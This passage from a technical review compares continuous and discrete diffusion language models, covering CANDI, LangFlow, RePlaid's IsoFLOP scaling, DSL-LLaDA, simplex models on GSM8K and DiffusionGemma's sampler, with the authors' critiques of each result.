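*CANDI* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) offers an explanation for the poor results of continuous models on text. It analyzes one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the true token's entry and 0 elsewhere, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every entry. SSD-LM's vectors of +K and −K are shifted and rescaled one-hot vectors, so the analysis applies to them too.

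Noise does two kinds of damage. It can push a wrong token to the top, which happens with probability

$$\rho = 1-\mathbb E\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac1\sigma+\epsilon\Big)^{V-1}\Big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. It also lowers the true token's rank. The expected share of wrong tokens with a higher entry than the true one is

$$r = \Phi\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt2}\Big)$$

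The vocabulary size V affects ρ but not r. The table applies the two formulas to a 27-character alphabet and to GPT-2's vocabulary:

| Vocabulary size | Wrong tokens above the true one, when the true token is on top half the time | Chance that the true token is on top, when 10% of wrong tokens are above it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 8% | 44% |
| 50,257 | 0.14% | 1% |

Pynadath and colleagues argue that a network learning from noisy text needs some readable tokens, so that it can learn that "York" often follows "New". It also needs positions with substantial noise, so that it can learn to move many uncertain positions together. With a vocabulary of 27 characters, one noise level can provide both. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, noise that leaves half the tokens in the text readable hardly disturbs the ranking, and increasing it enough to disturb the ranking leaves almost nothing readable.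 They call this mismatch temporal dissonance.

As the Cassini example showed, an SSD-LM block contains few readable tokens at most noise levels and becomes readable only late in a run. Its clean left context makes up for some of this, as does self-conditioning in TESS. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that continuous models came to rely on such additions because of the dissonance.

To test the account, they trained diffusion models on Text8, a character-level dataset, and on OpenWebText, which has a large vocabulary. One model added Gaussian noise to one-hot vectors and the other to embeddings. They varied the sampling temperature and compared the resulting trade-off curves. On Text8, the curves plotted the share of valid words against the share of unique words, and both continuous models came fairly close to the masked model MDLM. On OpenWebText, the curves plotted generative perplexity against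 entropy. The one-hot model was orders of magnitude worse than MDLM there, and the embedding model collapsed into text with very low entropy.

CANDI leaves a random share of positions clean and adds Gaussian noise to the rest, so it can set the number of readable tokens and the noise level separately. It predicts token probabilities with a softmax and trains with a weighted cross-entropy. On OpenWebText, it beat MDLM at 8, 16 and 32 passes and matched it at 64. It also beat the uniform model Duo at settings where generative perplexity was below about 40.

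These results fit the theory, but the two datasets differ in much more than vocabulary size. A cleaner test would tokenize the same text with several vocabularies. The theory may also underestimate how much information a noisy state carries. If 0.14 per cent of 50,256 wrong tokens rank above the true one, that is only about 70 tokens, so the state still makes most of the vocabulary unlikely. A network could combine such partial evidence from many positions even if no single token could be identified on its own. Embedding models from 2026 that use GPT-2's vocabulary do not collapse, so the failure can be avoided without CANDI's clean positions.

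### LangFlow and its three perplexities

One of those models is LangFlow, with 130 million parameters. Like CDCD, it predicts a softmax from noisy embeddings and uses it for score interpolation. In *LangFlow*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) plotted the training loss against time on a schedule borrowed from image generation. Almost all of the loss fell in the noisiest fifth of the schedule. In the other four fifths, the network could already identify the tokens, so most training examples taught it very little and most sampling steps did very little to determine the text.

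A schedule fitted to the loss lowered LangFlow's generative perplexity from about 1,000 to 154, and self-conditioning improved it further. A poor schedule may therefore explain part of the collapse that Pynadath and colleagues observed in their embedding model.

On OpenWebText, with 1,024 steps, LangFlow reached a generative perplexity of 36.5. Duo scored 77.7, MDLM 104.9 and an autoregressive model 35.9, all with the same network architecture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LangFlow's samples have lower entropy than those of some discrete models, which makes this comparison less favourable to LangFlow than it looks.

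LangFlow's perplexity on held-out text is harder to determine because the result depends on how it is calculated. Its sampler follows a deterministic path, and the probability of a text depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that path. With self-conditioning, a small change in the state affects the prediction both directly and through the previous prediction. If the calculation ignores the indirect effect, the perplexity bound is 24.6, close to MDLM's 23.2. Including it raises the bound to 33.3. A third calculation, based on a random sampler, gives 32.2.

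The higher figures are more credible, because they agree with each other and because the indirect effect is a real part of the model. LangFlow therefore rivals discrete models on generative perplexity but probably not on likelihood. Chen and colleagues report that LangFlow beats the autoregressive model on four of seven outside datasets, but those perplexities come from the calculation that ignores the indirect effect.

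### How much compute it takes to match an autoregressive model

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, compared model families at equal training compute. They built RePlaid by giving Plaid, an embedding model with 16 numbers per token, the same type of Transformer as MDLM and Duo. RePlaid predicts a softmax over tokens but trains mainly on Plaid's likelihood bound instead of cross-entropy.

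Their method, IsoFLOP analysis, trains models of several sizes on a fixed compute budget, so smaller models see more text. A curve through the results shows which size gives the lowest loss for that budget. Repeating this for five budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, shows how the best loss falls as compute grows.

| Model | Training compute needed to match the autoregressive loss |
|---|---|
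| MDLM (masked) | 14 times |
| RePlaid with self-conditioning | 20 times |
| Duo (uniform) | 22 times |
| RePlaid without self-conditioning | 27 times |

An earlier study, using a different protocol, estimated Plaid's gap at 64 times. At its best model size for a given compute budget, RePlaid also has about 1.8 times fewer parameters than MDLM or Duo, so each pass through the network takes less compute.

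The ratios may overstate how far diffusion lags, because the autoregressive loss is exact while the diffusion losses are upper bounds. The ratios also come from small models, so the trend may not hold for models with billions of parameters. Training a 231-million-parameter MDLM with the largest compute budget took about 32 hours on eight Nvidia GB200 processors.

On OpenWebText, RePlaid's perplexity bound was 22.1, compared with 23.1 for the best version of MDLM, 25.2 for Duo and 17.5 for the autoregressive model. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of RePlaid at a time:

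| Version | Perplexity bound |
|---|---|
| Full model | 22.1 |
| Without the Gaussian evidence added to the logits | 22.5 |
| Without self-conditioning | 23.6 |
| With a fixed noise schedule | 24.4 |
| With an extra cross-entropy loss | 26.1 |
| With random, frozen embeddings | 39.4 |

The cross-entropy result matters most for models that aim to give reliable token probabilities. Cross-entropy trains those probabilities directly, but it also spreads the embeddings apart, which raised RePlaid's bound by 4 points. Larger weights on the extra loss raised it further. The test favours the full model, which minimises exactly this bound. It also does not rule out a model with both good probabilities and good likelihood. For example, cross-entropy could train the network while only the likelihood bound shapes the embeddings.

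Freezing the embeddings causes a large loss, but the resulting figure of 39.4 cannot be used to estimate how much SSD-LM loses by using fixed vectors. The frozen embeddings are 50,000 random vectors crowded together in 16 dimensions, whereas SSD-LM's vectors are all equally far apart.

Self-conditioning, which feeds the model's predictions back to it, has a drawback in sampling. With self-conditioning and 1,024 steps, RePlaid's generative perplexity fell to about 21, but its entropy was the lowest of all the models tested. Its MAUVE was also worse at 512 and 1,024 steps than at fewer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which each step makes the model more confident in its previous prediction. Without self-conditioning, RePlaid had higher MAUVE than Duo at every number of steps tested.

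### Training on noisy embeddings and sampling with masks

*Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* describes a way to add continuous noise to an existing masked model. The method, DSL, gives every token an embedding of length 1 and forms the noisy state

$$z = \gamma\,e + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

where e is the token's embedding and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. At γ = 0 the state is zero and acts as a mask. At large γ it points clearly to one token. Because all embeddings have the same length, the state contains all the evidence about the token and the network does not need to know γ. Each position can therefore have its own noise level. The network predicts a softmax and trains with cross-entropy.

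The developers fine-tuned a public MDLM checkpoint with about 0.1 billion parameters in this way and generated texts of 1,024 tokens. The table gives MAUVE scores on the 0-to-1 scale. A remasking sampler can mask tokens again after revealing them.

| Training | Sampler | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Standard | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
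| MDLM with DSL | Standard | 0.402 | 0.481 | 0.506 | 0.495 |
| MDLM | Remasking | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 |
| MDLM with DSL | Remasking | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.651 | 0.722 |

The autoregressive reference scored 0.760. Training MDLM for the same number of extra steps without DSL did not produce similar gains. These scores are not comparable with SSD-LM's 97.89 out of 100, which came from short continuations of human prompts.

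In all four rows, the sampler uses only masks and clean tokens, so no distribution passes from one step to the next. The improvement must therefore come from training on partly noisy tokens. A DSL model trained from scratch on Text8 had a likelihood bound of 1.45 bits per character, which is better than Plaid's 1.48 but worse than MDLM's 1.40 and an autoregressive Transformer's 1.23.

In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, for only 1,000 training steps. They trained a second copy with ordinary masking on the same data and compute, so differences between the two can be attributed to the continuous noise.

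One test suggests why such training helps. Yu and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in held-out text with random ones. The model trained with DSL restored 48.5 per cent of the replaced tokens and left 98.7 per cent of the others unchanged, compared with 10.4 and 90.6 per cent for the control. A sampler's mistakes are also wrong tokens in otherwise useful text, so a network that can detect likely errors should be less likely to base later predictions on them. But the DSL model left most plausible factual errors uncorrected.

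DSL-LLaDA can also keep its state continuous until the end. Each position then holds 100 numbers, and each step moves it towards the average embedding of the 512 most probable tokens. With at most 16 passes, this sampler had the highest ROUGE-1 score in all four summarisation tests, and in open-ended writing its rate of immediately repeated words stayed below 9 per cent. LLaDA either stopped after a few dozen words or, when forced to write more, repeated itself at rates above 60 per cent. With 32 or more passes, LLaDA became competitive on the datasets with long summaries, and at 128 passes its repetition was no longer a problem. The continuous state is most useful when there are few passes, because a masked model must then fix many tokens at once.

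DSL-LLaDA was also slightly better calibrated than the original LLaDA. When Yu and colleagues hid 30 per cent of the tokens in a text, its expected calibration error was 0.026, compared with 0.039 for LLaDA. These figures measure calibration in predicting the original tokens, not the correctness of finished answers.

### Simplex Diffusion Models on maths problems

Deschenaux and colleagues compared their simplex model with masked, uniform and autoregressive models on TinyGSM, a set of 11.8 million synthetic maths problems with solutions in Python. All the models had the same 12-layer design and 168 million parameters. The table gives the models' scores on GSM8K.

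| Model | Passes | Temperature | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, most probable token | One per token | Not applicable | 62.6% |
| Simplex, top-token input, self-conditioning | About 8,000 | 0.1 | 57.0% |
| Simplex, top-token input, self-conditioning | 512 | 0.1 | 50.2% |
| Simplex, averaged input | 512 | 0.1 | 49.0% |
| Masked, self-conditioning | 512 | 0.1 | 45.8% |
| Simplex, averaged input | 512 | 1 | 45.8% |
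| Uniform, with a correcting sampler | 512 | 1 | 36.8% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The simplex model's 3.2-point lead over masked diffusion at low temperature could therefore be partly due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain its 9-point lead over uniform diffusion at a temperature of 1.

Deschenaux and colleagues motivate their design by its ability to carry uncertainty from one state to the next, but they got their best results without using it. The amount of randomness in their sampler is adjustable, and at the maximum setting the next state depends on the old one only through the single token drawn at each position. At a temperature of 1, this setting solved 45.8 per cent of the problems, but accuracy fell to 12.6 per cent when the sampler kept as much of the old state as the method allows.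 The advantage over discrete diffusion must therefore come from something else, perhaps from training on partly noisy tokens, as it does in DSL.

In a similar test, RePlaid solved 42.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems without self-conditioning, compared with 40.3 per cent for the best discrete model without it. Embedding and simplex models can thus both compete with discrete diffusion on this task, at least with networks of this size.

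The simplex model also matched masked and uniform diffusion on OpenWebText with the logit adjustments described earlier. Deschenaux and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models.

### What DiffusionGemma uses

The largest recent model considered here, described in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), keeps its state discrete. The Google DeepMind model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Its developers converted it from the autoregressive Gemma 4, using less than 10 per cent of that model's training tokens. It uses uniform diffusion on blocks of 256 tokens and predicts a softmax over a vocabulary of 262,000.

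At each step, DiffusionGemma's sampler draws tokens, keeps those at the positions with the lowest entropy and replaces the rest with random ones. Sampling alone would discard the predicted probabilities, so the model also averages the token embeddings using the whole softmax as weights, passes the average through a small network and feeds the result into the next step alongside the tokens. Together, these inputs are far smaller than a logit-space state, which would need 67 million numbers for one block.

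The developers chose discrete diffusion partly because the states of continuous models can drift into empty regions between embeddings, where rounding produces unrelated words. They also say that rounding breaks the likelihood bound. These objections apply more to models that round at every step than to CDCD, LangFlow or RePlaid, which choose tokens only at the end. RePlaid's likelihood bound accounts for that final choice.

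DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass and roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor, but it is less capable than Gemma 4. The same weights can also generate text from left to right, and in that mode they score higher than in diffusion mode but lower than the original Gemma 4. So the loss comes partly from the conversion and partly from generating tokens in parallel.

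DiffusionGemma's probabilities also can't be assumed to match true token frequencies, as they might be after cross-entropy training alone. After fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the developers used reinforcement learning and distillation to improve answers and reduce the number of steps, and this deliberately lowered the entropy of the predictions. Low entropy can also accompany bad text. Before the reinforcement learning and distillation stage, with a limit of 48 steps, the model often fell into repetitive loops. Its entropy then collapsed, and the sampler stopped early because the predictions looked settled.

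### Separating the two costs

Masked and uniform discrete diffusion models also predict a full softmax for each token, so predicting these probabilities does not in itself make a continuous model worse. If a continuous model produces worse text, the cause must be its continuous state or the way it learns to predict the probabilities.

For embeddings, the IsoFLOP study gives the best estimate. RePlaid needs about 1.4 times as much training compute as MDLM to reach the same loss, but slightly less compute than Duo. These differences are small compared with the factor of 14 between MDLM and an autoregressive model. Most of the likelihood gap therefore comes from diffusion, or from the looseness of its bounds, rather than from the continuous state.

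Self-conditioning, which passes the prediction to the next step, seems to be a net benefit for likelihood, since it lowers RePlaid's compute gap from 27 to 20 times. The effect differs in masked models. Chen and colleagues found that self-conditioning improved MDLM's generative perplexity but worsened its perplexity on held-out text, and they do not have a full explanation.

There is no comparable estimate for the logit-space models. SSD-LM, TESS and TESS 2 differ from their discrete counterparts in training data, starting weights and samplers. A useful experiment would adapt one pretrained model separately to logit-space, embedding and masked diffusion, with the same data, compute and number of passes. Running the logit-space version with and without self-conditioning would show how much quality depends on the probabilities that the projection discards.
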